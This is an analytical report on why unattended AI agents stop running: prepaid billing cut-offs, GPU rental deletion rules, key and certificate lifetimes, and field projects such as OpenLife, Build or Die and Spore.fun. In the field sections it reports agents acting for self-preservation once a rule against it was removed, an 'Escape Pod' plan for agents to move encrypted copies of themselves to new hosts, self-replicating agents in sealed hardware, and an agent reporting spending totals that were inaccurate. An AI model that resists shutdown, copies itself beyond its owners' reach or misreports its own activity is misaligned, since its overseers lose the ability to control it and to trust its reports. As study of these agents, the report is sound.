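The cut-off can come a few minutes after a prepaid balance runs out. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* warns customers not to rely on the balance as an instant spending limit, because usage still being processed can push it below zero. OpenAI and Google both deduct the shortfall from the customer's next purchase. A reply in *API Billing behaviour*, a thread on the forum of the Chinese model developer Moonshot AI, describes a similar delay of a few minutes there. For an agent that spends $15 a day, ten extra minutes cost about 10 cents.

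At Google, an empty balance disables every API key in every project on the billing account at once. The projects do not drop back to the free tier, so a customer with several forgotten agents would lose all of them together. When an account reaches its monthly spending cap, which is $250 at the lowest paid tier and $2,000 at the next, Google pauses the service only until the first of the following month. An agent that retries its calls would then start working again without help.

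Unused credits at OpenAI and Google expire a year after purchase, as Anthropic's do. Credits that OpenAI customers buy in Japan after 13 November 2026 last only 180 days. The model did not include expiry, which means that an abandoned account without automatic reload runs out of credit within a year of the last purchase, however large the balance. A key with an 11% yearly hazard has only about a 10% chance of failing in that time, so money runs out first in at least nine cases out of ten. In the model, key and money were equally likely to fail first at a balance of $34,500, but an agent that spends $15 a day can use at most $5,475 before the credits expire. An agent that spends $1 a day from a $600 balance would stop after 365 days instead of 600, with $235 unspent.

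Providers don't always warn owners before prepaid credits expire. *$1,060 in Prepaid API Credits Expired Without a Single Notification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a customer who made five purchases over a year and came back to a balance of zero. According to the post, support staff replied that OpenAI does not guarantee reminders. Anthropic warned at least one customer. *Tell HN*, a 2025 Hacker News post by maytc, quotes a notice that gave the expiry date and recommended turning on auto-reload to avoid an interruption.

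OpenAI turns on auto-reload during setup unless the customer switches it off. At Anthropic and Google the customer has to set it up, and Moonshot AI doesn't offer it. An owner who accepts every default therefore gets an agent that runs until the card fails at OpenAI, but only until the first balance is gone at Anthropic or Google. OpenAI's default first purchase is $10, which would not last a day at $15 a day, so how long an agent runs there depends almost entirely on auto-reload.

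A consumer subscription can also fund an agent. Anthropic includes monthly API credits in its Max, Ultra and Team plans for customers who link the plan to a developer account, and it spends those credits before any purchased ones. Unused monthly credits expire at the end of each billing cycle. An agent whose needs fit within the monthly credits has no balance that could run down over the years, but it depends on a subscription that its owner may be keeping for other reasons.

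A failed card can stop an agent even if it runs on prepaid Gemini credits. Google keeps a customer's prepaid credits and postpaid cloud services on one billing account, and suspends both if the postpaid bill is overdue. An unpaid storage bill of a few cents could therefore stop an agent that has thousands of dollars left for model calls.

### Rented GPUs

Firms that rent out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, tend to be stricter than the large clouds because an idle customer occupies expensive hardware. Vast.ai, a marketplace for such rentals, sells credits by card or cryptocurrency. According to its guide, *Billing*, it stops a customer's machines when the balance reaches zero and schedules their data for deletion. The customer can still copy the data off before it is deleted.

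When an account's balance reaches zero, Runpod, another rental firm, stops machines that have a network volume (a separate disk that outlasts the machine) and keeps their data. It terminates machines without one, and their data is lost. Runpod warns elsewhere that it may delete storage when an account runs out of funds, so even data on a network volume could be lost.

Under VESSL Cloud's *Credit exhaustion policy*, the company pauses everything when credit reaches zero, waits 24 hours, then terminates the workspaces and deletes their data. Leafcloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes more warning, with one email when about three days of credit remain and another when less than a day remains. After credit reaches zero, machines rented by the day have one more hour, and those rented by the month have one more day.

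These periods are much shorter than the months AWS allows, and they leave an owner very little chance to save the agent. If the forum-reading agent ran its own model on a machine at VESSL Cloud and kept its notes there, an owner who was away for a weekend could return to find both gone. The owner would then have to rebuild the agent from whatever copy existed elsewhere, as after deletion at a large cloud.

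Balances can also drain fast. Runpod limits spending to $80 an hour by default, and at that rate $600 lasts seven and a half hours. In a post on Runpod's site about managing account funds, the writer recalls forgetting to stop a machine before bed and waking to an empty balance. Runpod can top up an account from a stored card, but only if the owner turns this on while the balance is at least $100. On hardware at these prices, an abandoned agent without automatic payment would run out of money long before most keys expired.

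### What prepayment changes

When its balance runs out, a prepaid agent stops within minutes or, at the more lenient rental firms, within a day. It has no overdue period in which to keep working, and it leaves no debt beyond a small negative balance. A postpaid agent can run up a month of charges before the first payment fails, then keep working for an unknown number of days.

Until the balance runs out, however, prepayment removes much of what could interrupt the agent. Google's *Prepay for the Gemini API to get more control over your spend* presents it as a way to avoid surprise charges at the end of the month. Those charges also serve as a warning, because a postpaid agent adds a charge to somebody's card statement every month, and any one of them might prompt a sponsor to ask what it is for. A large prepayment appears only once, when the owner still knows what it is for.

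Google lets customers hold up to $5,000 in Gemini credits. An agent spending $15 a day can run on that for 333 days without a bank having to approve anything. A forgotten four-year card has a 23% chance of reaching its expiry date in the same period. If the owner's company forces keys to expire after 90 days and nobody installs new ones, the expired key stops the agent by day 90, with at least $3,650 unspent. If the key never has to be replaced, the money runs out first about 90% of the time.

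Auto-reload makes a prepaid account depend on a card again, and it charges the card more often than a monthly bill would. Google's example settings add $100 whenever the balance falls below $30. For an agent that spends $15 a day, that means about 55 charges a year instead of 12. If a bank refused 1% of charges at random, an assumed figure, the chance of at least one refusal in a year would be 42% instead of 11%. The company would also have less time to fix a refused charge. AWS might tolerate one for weeks, but $30 covers only two days of spending, so this agent could stop within two days unless the provider tried the card again. A $450 threshold would give the company 30 days.

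The frequent charges do produce more emails. Anthropic sends a receipt for every credit purchase, including automatic ones, and OpenAI notifies the customer when a recharge fails. With the settings above, a sponsor using Anthropic would get a receipt about once a week, which is more notice than most postpaid customers receive. But the receipts go to the account's billing email address, which nobody may be checking if the agent has been abandoned.

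Contracts and help pages show what a provider may do, but not how often or how quickly it acts. AWS can suspend an account on the day of a missed payment but may usually wait for weeks, and Google's "might" could mean anything from leniency to stopping service the same day. Rates of payment failure and account closure for the model would have to come from the providers' records of suspended accounts. The delays below are therefore limits and stated policies. The two-day figure for auto-reload assumes spending of $15 a day and a $30 reload threshold.

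| Funding | What triggers the stop | Delay until compute stops | Is a person alerted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpaid, AWS | Unpaid bill | No fixed delay; suspension can follow notice at once | Yes, by automated emails |
| Postpaid, Google Cloud | Declined or overdue payment | No fixed delay, then a short shutdown lag | The decline appears in the account's transaction history |
| Postpaid, Azure (Microsoft) | Missed or failed payment | No fixed delay; everything works while Past Due | Yes, by email and in the web console |
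| Postpaid, Alchemy | Three failed charges | About two days | Yes, by email at suspension |
| Prepaid model credits, no reload | Empty balance, or credits a year old | Minutes | Not reliably; OpenAI customers may get no expiry reminder |
| Prepaid model credits with auto-reload | Refused reload | Until the remaining balance is spent, here two days | Yes at OpenAI, by email |
| Prepaid GPU rental, Runpod | Empty balance | None | Only if the owner turns on low-balance alerts |
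| Prepaid rental, Leafcloud | Empty balance | One hour or one day | Yes, by two emails before zero |

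## Measurements: how long keys and tokens stay valid

The 11% yearly hazard in the worked examples comes from keys that developers published by accident. A developer writes a key into a program and uploads the program to the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone can read the key. Security companies scan new uploads for such keys, test whether they work, and sometimes test them again years later. Keys that stay private have no comparable public record.

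### Retesting leaked keys

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub uploads in 2025. Its survival figures cover a smaller group: keys that it could check with the issuing service and that worked when it found them. In January 2026 it retested the keys from 2022. With 64% still working after about four years, the constant hazard *c* is

$$c = \frac{-\ln 0.64}{4} = \frac{0.446}{4} = 0.11$$

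At that rate, half the keys would fail within a little over six years. This median life is an extrapolation, since more than half of the 2022 keys still work.

GitGuardian describes these keys as four years old, but it found them over the whole of 2022, so their average age at the retest was probably closer to three and a half years. That would raise the hazard to 13% and lower the median to 5.4 years.

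| Year found | Still working in early 2026 | Approximate average age | Implied yearly hazard | Share predicted if a fifth fail at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% | 3.5 years | 13% | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% | 2.5 years | 17% | 68% |
| 2024 | 70% | 1.5 years | 24% | 73% |
| 2025 | 77% | 6 months | 52% | 77% |

The pattern fits better if many keys fail soon after they leak and the rest fail slowly than if the hazard is constant, which would give the same rate in every row. The last column assumes that a fifth of the keys fail almost immediately and the others fail at 6.4% a year. Its values are within three percentage points of every observed figure.

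Leon, in *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, tracked 10,000 working keys daily for 31 days after they appeared on GitHub in autumn 2023. In that time, 26% stopped working, and owners who revoked a key most often did so in the first three days. If keys had continued to stop working at that monthly rate, only about 3% would still have worked after a year, far below what GitGuardian found.

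Newer leaked keys may be failing slightly faster than older ones did. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025) reported that 70% of the 2022 keys still worked when they were about two and a half years old. A year later, when the 2023 keys reached the same age, 66% still worked. The difference is small, and the two groups may contain different kinds of keys.

The slower 6.4% rate probably fits an agent whose key never leaked better, because the early failures largely come from owners reacting to a leak. At that rate, an unrenewed card would fail before the key in 88% of the forgotten-card cases, instead of 81%.

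### How leaked keys differ from an agent's keys

Owners of leaked keys may get warnings that owners of private keys don't. GitGuardian emailed 2.5 million alerts in 2025 to people who had uploaded secrets. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* reports that researchers found more than 22,000 working keys on GitLab and Bitbucket, two other code-hosting sites, and notified the owners. Six months later, 80.9% of the keys still worked. A 19% loss in half a year is faster than GitGuardian's long-run rate, so warnings seem to prompt some owners to act.

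Truffle Security found that AWS keys on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those on the other two sites. GitHub passes leaked keys to the services that issued them, which can act without waiting for the owner. GitGuardian's GitHub figures therefore probably overstate how often a key that is kept private fails.

Other differences work in the opposite direction. A company that replaces its keys regularly may be less likely to publish one, so leaked keys may come disproportionately from careless owners. This matters less for an unattended agent, because its owner is by definition not maintaining the keys. That owner would probably also miss GitGuardian's email.

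Some of the recorded key failures may be payment failures. GitGuardian's chart labels every key that stopped working as "rotated", but a failed check shows only that the service refused the key. Since suspending an AWS account also makes its keys stop working, unpaid bills and closed accounts must explain some of the 36% loss among the 2022 keys. Their share is unknown, but excluding those cases would lower the credential hazard.

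In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) tested AWS keys with a request that returns only the account's identifier, and OpenAI keys with a similar identity request. A key on an account with no credit left would probably pass such a test even though it could no longer buy a model call.

GitGuardian and Truffle Security both sell tools for finding leaked keys, so they benefit if old keys look common and dangerous. Demir and colleagues, who are academics, reached a broadly similar result, although they used Truffle Security's scanner. They examined about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services. Archived copies of the sites showed that the keys had been public for 12 months on average. The keys stayed valid for longer than that, because they all still worked when the researchers found them.

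The researchers then emailed the owners and kept testing the keys. Of 1,175 keys that worked at the start, 865 still worked after 14 days and 660 after 172 days, so 44% had stopped working. Many owners deleted the key from the website without disabling it, so an agent using the same key elsewhere would have kept running.

Their data also suggest that model keys may not last as long as the average key. Of 1,037 strings in the format of an OpenAI key, only 181 (17%) worked, compared with 19% for AWS. Demir and colleagues explain the rest as keys that had already been revoked or replaced. GitGuardian's survival figures exclude such keys because they cover only keys that worked when found. But nobody recorded when the OpenAI keys that failed were created or disabled, so a hazard rate can't be calculated from them.

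### How old company keys are

Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring and security software, can see the ages of its customers' keys, including keys that never leaked. Datadog (2025) reported that 59% of AWS IAM users, identities for people and programs within an AWS account, had a key more than a year old. The figure was 55% for Google Cloud service accounts, identities for programs, and 40% for applications registered in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service.

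Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) uses data from September 2026 and changes the measure to the share with active keys created in the past year, which was 43% for AWS, 41% for Google Cloud and 66% for Entra ID. Subtracting these figures from 100% gives an estimate of the share with older keys. The estimate is fairly reliable for AWS, where Datadog counts only each user's oldest key. It is less certain for the other two because Datadog doesn't explain how it counts an account with both an old key and a new one.

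| Identities with long-lived keys | Over one year old, 2024 | Over one year old, 2025 | Over one year old, 2026 (estimate) | Over three years old, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS IAM users | 60% | 59% | 57% | 30% |
| Google Cloud service accounts | 62% | 55% | 59% | 29% |
| Entra ID applications | 46% | 40% | 34% | 13% |

In the new edition, the share of AWS users with keys more than three years old is 30%, up from 20% in 2023. Old keys have become less common at Microsoft.

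We can check the 11% hazard against the ages of working keys, although a key's current age doesn't tell us how long it will last. If companies created keys at a steady rate and 11% failed each year, about 72% of working keys would be more than three years old. Datadog found 30% at AWS. Company keys may fail much faster than leaked ones, at about 40% a year. Or companies may create more keys every year, which makes the typical key younger. If the number of new keys grew by a third each year, an 11% hazard would produce Datadog's 30%. That growth is plausible, since GitGuardian's count of new leaked secrets rose 34% in 2025.

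Even if the key's failure rate were 40% a year, the agent with 40 days of money would have about a 96% chance of running out of money before its key failed. The rate matters more for an agent whose card nobody renews. At 40%, the key and the card would be about equally likely to fail first.

Many of the old keys may belong to software that no longer runs. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that more than half of the AWS users with keys over a year old had credentials unused for 90 days. It is unclear how this affects the hazard for a key in use. Owners may forget an unused key, but they may also avoid replacing a heavily used one because something could break. GitGuardian found that each working key on computers infected by the Shai-Hulud 2 malware appeared in about eight places. An owner replacing such a key might have to update every copy.

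Long-lived keys are also common for cloud-hosted models. According to Datadog, nearly half of the organisations using Google's Gemini service have long-lived Gemini keys. Azure creates such keys by default for its AI services, and 97% of Azure organisations leave that setting unchanged. Only 17% of organisations on Bedrock, AWS's model service, use the equivalent keys, so an agent there is more likely to rely on temporary credentials.

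### Credentials that expire on schedule

Temporary cloud credentials typically last minutes or hours, but the server renews them automatically as long as its cloud identity and account remain active.

Automated software pipelines increasingly use short-lived credentials too. Datadog found that 54% of organisations connecting GitHub's automation service to AWS used only such credentials, compared with 22% for Google Cloud and 5% for Azure. An agent that updates its own software through a pipeline of this kind may never need a person to replace a key.

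*Web certificates.* A web certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site for a domain name. The forum-reading agent needs one to publish its digest securely, but not to call a model. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) set a timetable for shortening the maximum life of these certificates from 398 days to 47. The group, made up of certificate issuers and browser makers, argued that the facts in a certificate, such as who controls a domain, become less reliable with time. No member voted against the change, but five issuers abstained.

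The limit on how long a TLS certificate can stay valid fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026. According to DigiCert, a certificate issuer, it will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029. *47-Day TLS Certificates* (Hicks, 2026) confirmed in November that the 200-day limit was in effect. Each limit applies only to new certificates, so a 398-day certificate issued just before the first change can last until mid-April 2027.

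Automatic renewal makes shorter certificate lifetimes less of a threat. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* (2026) gives 90 days as the current default, with six-day certificates optional. EFF, the digital rights group behind the renewal program Certbot, says Certbot normally renews a certificate when a third of its lifetime remains. For a 90-day certificate, that leaves 30 days to retry if renewal fails.

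A renewal script written for longer certificate lifetimes can still let a certificate expire. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* says the default lifetime will fall to 64 days on 10 February 2027 and 45 days on 16 February 2028, and warns that renewing every 60 days will then be too slow. If the forum-reading agent used a script that renewed every 60 days, its site would have an expired certificate for the last 15 days of each cycle. The agent would keep running, but readers would see browser warnings.

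Let's Encrypt will also require more frequent proof that the customer controls the domain. It can now reuse a successful check for 30 days, but by 2028 that will fall to seven hours. If the developer stops paying for the domain and loses control of it, the next renewal will fail. The failure would show up as an expired certificate, even though a missed payment caused it.

Package-registry tokens, which an unattended agent might use to maintain a package, are more likely to need a person to replace them. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) introduced a 90-day maximum, with a default of seven days, for new tokens that can publish to npm, its registry of JavaScript packages. Previously, these tokens could last indefinitely. On 9 December 2025, GitHub permanently revoked an older type of token and limited each new sign-in session to two hours (*npm classic tokens revoked, session-based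 auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025).

Those revocations could stop automated jobs whose owners had done nothing wrong. CircleCI, which runs automated software builds, tells affected customers in its help page *npm is seeing error code E401 / 401 unauthorized from NPM registry* to create new tokens or switch to another sign-in method. No payment had failed, and many of the old tokens might otherwise have worked for years. A provider's policy change can invalidate many credentials on one day, which a constant hazard doesn't capture.

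GitHub has since made it harder for an agent to renew its own access. Some npm tokens let automated programs bypass two-factor authentication, a second identity check at sign-in. Programs could once use these tokens to create new ones, but a person must now complete the second check, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). GitHub also plans to stop these tokens from publishing packages directly, starting in January 2027. Programs will still be able to use them to submit updates, but a maintainer will have to approve each one.

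An agent can avoid this expiry problem if its owner has set up trusted publishing, in which an approved build service proves its identity to npm each time it publishes, so there is no stored publishing token to replace. An agent that only downloads private packages may not face the limit either because, according to CircleCI, read-only npm tokens have no 90-day maximum.

### Which credentials can fail before the money

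Expiry matters most when a credential needs a person to replace it and expires before the money runs out. The table compares the lifetimes of common credentials with the 40-day balance from the earlier example and with a card that has two years left and will not renew. For credentials with a fixed lifetime, the 40-day column assumes the owner left at a random point in that lifetime, unless noted otherwise.

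| Credential | Maximum life | Who replaces it | Fails before a 40-day balance? | Fails before a two-year card? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model or cloud key with no expiry date | None | Nobody has to | About 1% of cases | About 20% of cases |
| Temporary cloud credential | Usually minutes or hours | Software | Seldom | Seldom |
| Let's Encrypt certificate with automatic renewal | 90 days by default | Software | Seldom | Only if renewal breaks |
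| Web certificate renewed by hand | 200 days | A person | About 20% of cases | Yes |
| Key under a company's 90-day rule | 90 days | A person, unless the company automates it | About 44% of cases | Yes, without automation |
| New npm publishing token with default settings | 7 days | A person | Yes | Yes |
| npm sign-in session | 2 hours | A person | Yes | Yes |

Some of these failures would stop only part of the agent's work. If the npm token expires, the agent can't publish a new version, but it can still call a model and spend money on further attempts. An expired model key stops the agent altogether.

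The table also covers only one credential at a time, while an agent may need several. Suppose it needs four keys, each with an independent 11% yearly hazard, and losing any one of them stops it. A 40-day balance would still run out first about 95% of the time. But if the agent relied on an unrenewed four-year card at a random point in its life, one of the keys would fail first about 53% of the time. The keys probably aren't fully independent, since one neglectful owner may hold all of them, and an agent can often work without a minor tool. Still, an agent that depends on many outside services is more likely to lose access before its owner's card expires than the agent in the single-key example.

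## Field deployments: what stopped agents living on a budget

Retests of leaked keys show how long a credential can last, but not whether an agent's money would have run out first. A few projects have come closer to testing this by giving agents a real budget and letting them try to earn more.

### OpenLife: six agents with $600 each

OpenLife, the main study of this kind, ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks in spring 2026. The researchers wanted to know whether an agent that had to fund itself would begin to behave like a living thing. Two agents used Anthropic's Claude, two used Google's Gemini and one used OpenAI's GPT. The sixth, nyx, ran on a local model, so no outside company could cut off its model access over an unpaid bill. Each agent was supposed to run until its $600 was gone.

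One agent, sami, started on 27 March and blogged about its circumstances. According to sami openlife's *$600 to Live* (2026), sami's creator told it on the third day that the $600 was for thirty days, after which it would have to earn its own living or "die".

None of the six earned enough to keep running after that money ran out, and the researchers began an allowance of $15 a day on 9 May. Sami had been running for 43 days by then, so if its $600 ran out that day, it had spent an average of about $14 a day, close to the rate in the model's fixed-balance example.

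In its first days sami had only $1 a day, and waking every five minutes used 85 cents of it. In late April the researchers removed a default instruction that told the agents not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. The agents then did much more on their own initiative, which probably used up their balances faster. The researchers also changed other things during the run, so they don't attribute the extra activity to the changed instructions alone.

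By this account, payment failed first in all six cases. But the balance was a figure the researchers tracked themselves, and when it reached zero, they decided whether the agent would continue. They kept all six going, so no agent stopped for good because its budget ran out.

The study could hardly have detected a credential failure that ends a run, because people repaired what broke and would have fixed an expired key too. It also covered only six keys for twelve weeks. At a yearly hazard of 11% per key, the chance that at least one would fail in that time is about 14%.

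The credentials that failed were for websites where the agents were trying to earn money. samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* describes about 30 days of writing for dev.to, a site for programmers. The site then banned the account without explanation, and the API key stopped working. The Japanese site Zenn also suspended Sami's account. Sami kept running because the researchers provided its model access.

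A ban like this could indirectly stop an agent that had to earn its own budget. The agent would lose its income, spend its reserves and run out of money weeks later. Its log would record a payment failure, although the original cause was a lost account. The bans probably didn't matter this much to sami, which also found no work on sites that hadn't banned it. One marketplace for agents rejected all of sami's bids, and another never produced a job.

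Sami also had an early failure unrelated to money or access. Its sessions lasted about 30 minutes, and it had to set an alarm to start the next one. sami openlife's *Day 6* (2026) reports that it set 52 alarms over two days and all of them failed. An unattended agent with the same fault could sit idle indefinitely, even with money in its account and working keys.

### Did one agent support itself?

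Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* gives a popular but incorrect version of the OpenLife story, in which the researchers gave six agents $600 each and walked away, five ran out of money and shut down, and sami survived by working as a freelancer. Enterprise DNA took this from a single thread on X and advised readers to check the original source.

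The original source contradicts it. The researchers monitored the agents throughout, gave them all an allowance and found that none could sustain itself. Their paper covers only about twelve weeks, so some agents may have stopped later. Sami's own posts, however, show that it was not paying its way. In June it wrote in samiopenlife's *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost* that someone else funded its API calls.

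Its later sales were far too small to change that. samiopenlife's *108 Days* still lists only one book sale, for $5 on day 85. By 12 August, it had made eleven sales totaling $55, according to samiopenlife's *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells*. An allowance of $15 a day over the same eight weeks would come to about $855, so the books brought in roughly 6% of what sami needed. Even those sales relied on Masumori, one of the researchers, who set up the storefront and payment processing because sami couldn't.

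Sami's best-known figures, $2,370 spent and $50 earned by day 79, also need correcting. The spending total equals 79 days at $30 a day, but sami had already given the same total in a post dated 6 June, which it called day 75. Sami's earlier post, *What $15 a Day Buys You*, put the cost at $870 after 58 days, exactly $15 a day. These totals look like a daily rate multiplied by a number of days rather than measured spending.

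The researchers' figures imply a much lower total. By 6 June, sami had received its original $600 and 29 days of allowance at $15, or $1,035. The $30 rate may include costs that the researchers didn't charge to its budget. Or sami may have had the wrong rate in its notes, since it forgets everything between sessions and reconstructs its history from files. samiopenlife's *What I'm Selling and Why It Costs Five Dollars* contains a similar error. It describes sami as having lived for 84 days under a daily spending cap that resets at 7am in Tokyo, but the researchers had it on a fixed balance for about the first six weeks. Under a daily cap, running out of money stops the agent only until the next reset.

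The $50 came from a client who paid sami to build a bot in its second week. The researchers still count the $5 book sale as the first income any of their agents earned outside a task they had assigned. Both accounts can be true if the researchers arranged the bot job. This is plausible because sami had joined a company, Their Inc., on day 6 at the invitation of one of the people running it, but that doesn't prove it.

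Other agents' accounts of their finances deserve similar caution, because a plea for money is poor evidence that an agent is about to stop. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the news site Futurism received more than a dozen emails in six weeks from agents on a platform called iLands, most of them seeking paid work. One agent, Yun, wrote that every action drained its budget and that its service listing had received no orders in 26 days. If that was true, somebody else had been covering its costs for most of a month.

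### Build or Die: budgets and impatient owners

Build or Die was a commercial platform on which anyone could launch an agent with a goal and a starting balance. Every model call reduced that balance. According to Build or Die's *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets*, the platform gave each agent a Linux machine, a web address, an email account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and let it choose from more than 30 models.

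Balances could be tiny, since the launch post, Product Hunt's *build or die*, offered new users $5 of free credit without asking for a card. By the time it was published, 13 of the first 23 agents had already stopped. One had spent $11 a day on Claude Sonnet and lasted less than a week.

Build or Die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 stopped agents. Each entry includes a date, an epitaph and the number of cycles the agent completed (how many times it woke up to work), and some include a cause. The first 20 entries break down as follows.

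| Cause given | Agents | When they stopped (2026) | Cycles completed | Median cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget exhausted | 6 | 7–12 May | 152–950 | 213 |
| User killed | 5 | 21 April–3 May | 7–239 | 36 |
| None | 9 | 25 February–23 March | 5–653 | 67 |

Five of the 20 agents are labelled "user killed", although the page's heading implies that every agent stopped because its deposit ran out. Another nine have no recorded cause. All nine stopped before any of the labelled agents, so the platform probably began recording causes in late March or April. Budget exhaustion accounts for between six and 15 of the 20 stops, depending on how many of the unlabelled agents ran out of money.

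The epitaphs are too whimsical to establish what stopped the agents. One for an agent called moo-solver mentions fifty dollars and only five cycles, but spending a $50 deposit in five cycles would be unusually fast. Another gives the cause as tool calls that would not run. These 20 agents also may not represent all 66, because it is unclear how the platform ordered the list.

The labelled agents suggest that users who kill their agents tend to do so early. Four of the five agents that users killed had completed at most 38 cycles, while none of those that ran out of money stopped before cycle 152. A user can kill an agent before it has had time to spend its balance. One agent on the platform, theking, completed 464 cycles in 26 days, or about 18 a day. At that pace, the median agent that a user killed would have lasted two days, compared with 12 days for the median agent that ran out of money.

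These records contain almost no information about key expiry, because the platform provided the model access and individual agents had no provider keys of their own. If the platform had replaced a key, it would presumably have updated every agent at once. Small deposits also left little time for anything else to fail. An agent called site-where ran out of money after 194 cycles, having spent $2.61 on its website.

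Earnings seldom helped agents keep running. Theking charged one cent for each call to its token-information service and made 49 paid calls or sales to other agents in 26 days, worth 49 cents in total if each cost one cent. Such trade also moves money from one user's deposit to another's, so it can keep a successful agent running only by shortening the run of the agents that pay it. Model charges reduce both balances in the meantime.

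The platform later took its entire first season offline and now asks visitors on its home page whether they want another. Any agent still running then would have lost its machine and its model access together, however much money it had left.

### Spore.fun: rich agents with a deadline

Spore.fun's agents could finance themselves through speculation and raise far more than one cent at a time. A team at the computing network Phala launched the project in December 2024. Hu and Rong (2025) studied it in *Spore in the Wild*, using blockchain records, more than 17,000 social media posts and two interviews with its developers.

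Each agent issued its own memecoin, a cryptocurrency token that people buy mainly hoping its price will rise. Money from the token went into a treasury, which paid for computing on Phala's machines. The agent ran inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. It created its own login for the social network X and kept its wallet keys there, so a departing employee could not have taken the only copy of those credentials.

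An agent whose token reached a total value of $500,000 could create offspring, which inherited its settings with some random changes. An agent that missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, had to destroy itself, and its remaining money went to a communal treasury. An agent could therefore stop while it still had money and working credentials, in which case neither payment failure nor credential expiry would be the cause.

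The original agent's line produced 13 offspring, but by 18 May 2025 only the original was still alive. Its wallet held about $114,000. At OpenLife's $15 a day, that would cover more than 20 years without further income, provided the assets kept their value.

Hu and Rong found that automated traders known as snipers were an unexpected threat to the offspring agents and wiped out an early generation. The snipers watched the public wallets that paid for new launches and bought the first supply of each new token almost instantly. That left little for ordinary buyers, so the new agent struggled to attract money.

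The developers first responded by spreading the launch money over seven possible tokens and keeping the one that snipers had affected least, which annoyed legitimate buyers. Later they had agents start several launches, abandon any that looked suspicious and announce the address only once the buying looked natural. These changes helped later generations survive, but they mean that the agents were not truly unattended.

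The developers could also shut down any agent with a switch, and X could cut off its publicity. X limited how often agents could post, required a verified phone number for accounts that used its developer tools, and could suspend automated accounts. An agent whose account was suspended could still pay its computing bill, but it would lose its main way of attracting buyers for its token.

Sponsors of this kind can also disappear without making a formal decision. Hu and Rong describe how excitement on social media brought large sums to two of the offspring, Adam and Eve, almost as soon as their tokens appeared. Neither was alive by May. When buyers lose interest, the money stops arriving without anyone having to cancel a card or revoke a key.

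### Why silence does not reveal a cause

For most agents, the only sign that they have stopped is a lack of visible activity. The largest sample comes from Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) collected its posts and comments for twelve days and measured the lifespan of 15,082 accounts as the time from the first visible action to the last.

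The median lifespan was 2.48 minutes. About 41% of accounts lasted at least an hour, 24% lasted a day and 13.1% lasted 72 hours. These figures mainly reflect how often accounts posted, so they don't show that most agents stop almost at once.

An account that acted only once has a lifespan of zero, because its first action is also its last. This applied to 46.3% of accounts, so the median had to fall among the shortest-lived of the rest. If we leave out the accounts with a single action, the results look quite different:

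$$\frac{13.1\%}{100\% - 46.3\%} = 24\%$$

Of the accounts that acted more than once, 76% were still active after an hour, about 44% after a day, and nearly a quarter after 72 hours.

The end of the study also cut many recorded lifespans short. An agent that joined on the final afternoon could have a recorded lifespan of only a few hours at most, even if it is still posting now. The average fell from 85 hours for the earliest group to 0.7 hours for the latest, roughly as expected if the later agents simply had less time. Statisticians call this right-censoring, which means the observer knows that an agent lasted at least a certain time but not when it stopped.

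Some agents may have stayed active where the researchers could not see them. Their data included up to 100 comments on each post but not replies to those comments, and they couldn't tell who had voted. An agent that only read the forum would leave no trace, so the forum-reading agent from the hypothetical case would appear inactive on Moltbook from its first day, even though it published its digest elsewhere every morning.

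It is also unclear how many of these accounts were agents working by themselves. Price and colleagues cite reports that the site did little to check whether an account belonged to a person or a program. More than half of all posts fell within the same six hours of the day. That would make sense if people were starting many of the agents by hand, though other explanations are possible.

Even so, credential expiry probably doesn't explain most of the silence. At the 52% yearly hazard estimated for recently leaked keys, only about 0.4% of keys would fail within 72 hours. If all keys expired after 90 days and agents started at random points in that period, about 3% would expire in the first 72 hours. Payment failure is a more likely cause, because an agent can use up a small trial credit in a day. But someone who tried an agent once and then closed the program would leave the same record, and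 a new, much-discussed site probably had many such users.

Finding the cause requires evidence from the account or the machine, such as a billing notice or a full error message. If the machine is running but the agent hasn't tried to call its model, the fault may be a failed alarm like sami's. A message from the sponsor might be enough to explain why the agent stopped.

The OpenLife agents designed an "Escape Pod" protocol to address part of this problem. The group would have to agree that a member's host had died before an encrypted copy of that member could move elsewhere. This could reduce the risk of running two copies by mistake, but it would not show whether the host had died because of an unpaid bill or because its owner had switched it off.

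### When the sponsor stops first

Daimon, a small network of agents, is a weak example of sponsors withdrawing support. Each agent had an operator who paid for its computing and model calls and kept its scheduled jobs running on GitHub. On 28 February, someone drained 1.365 ETH (the cryptocurrency ether) from the network. In an account of the network's collapse written that day, *Network Post-Mortem* (2026), an agent called thoth reported that most operators then stopped running their agents.

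The timing makes it hard to blame the theft for everything. The network's original agent had been dormant since 21 February, after only three cycles. Thoth's account records only that two others had sent no recent signal. Thoth had completed 38 cycles, which would take 19 hours at the intended rate of one every half hour, so it was probably not running during most of the events it described. Its own operator was still paying, though thoth could not explain why. The account is best read as an anecdote about operators losing interest, perhaps faster after the theft.

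In the better-documented projects, too, the sponsor's decision determined how long the agent lasted. Owners on Build or Die ended runs that still had money left, and the OpenLife researchers continued runs that had none. Neither the agent's balance nor its keys would have predicted when it stopped. A person's decision that the agent is no longer worth running is therefore a third explanation for why agents stop, alongside payment failure and credential expiry.

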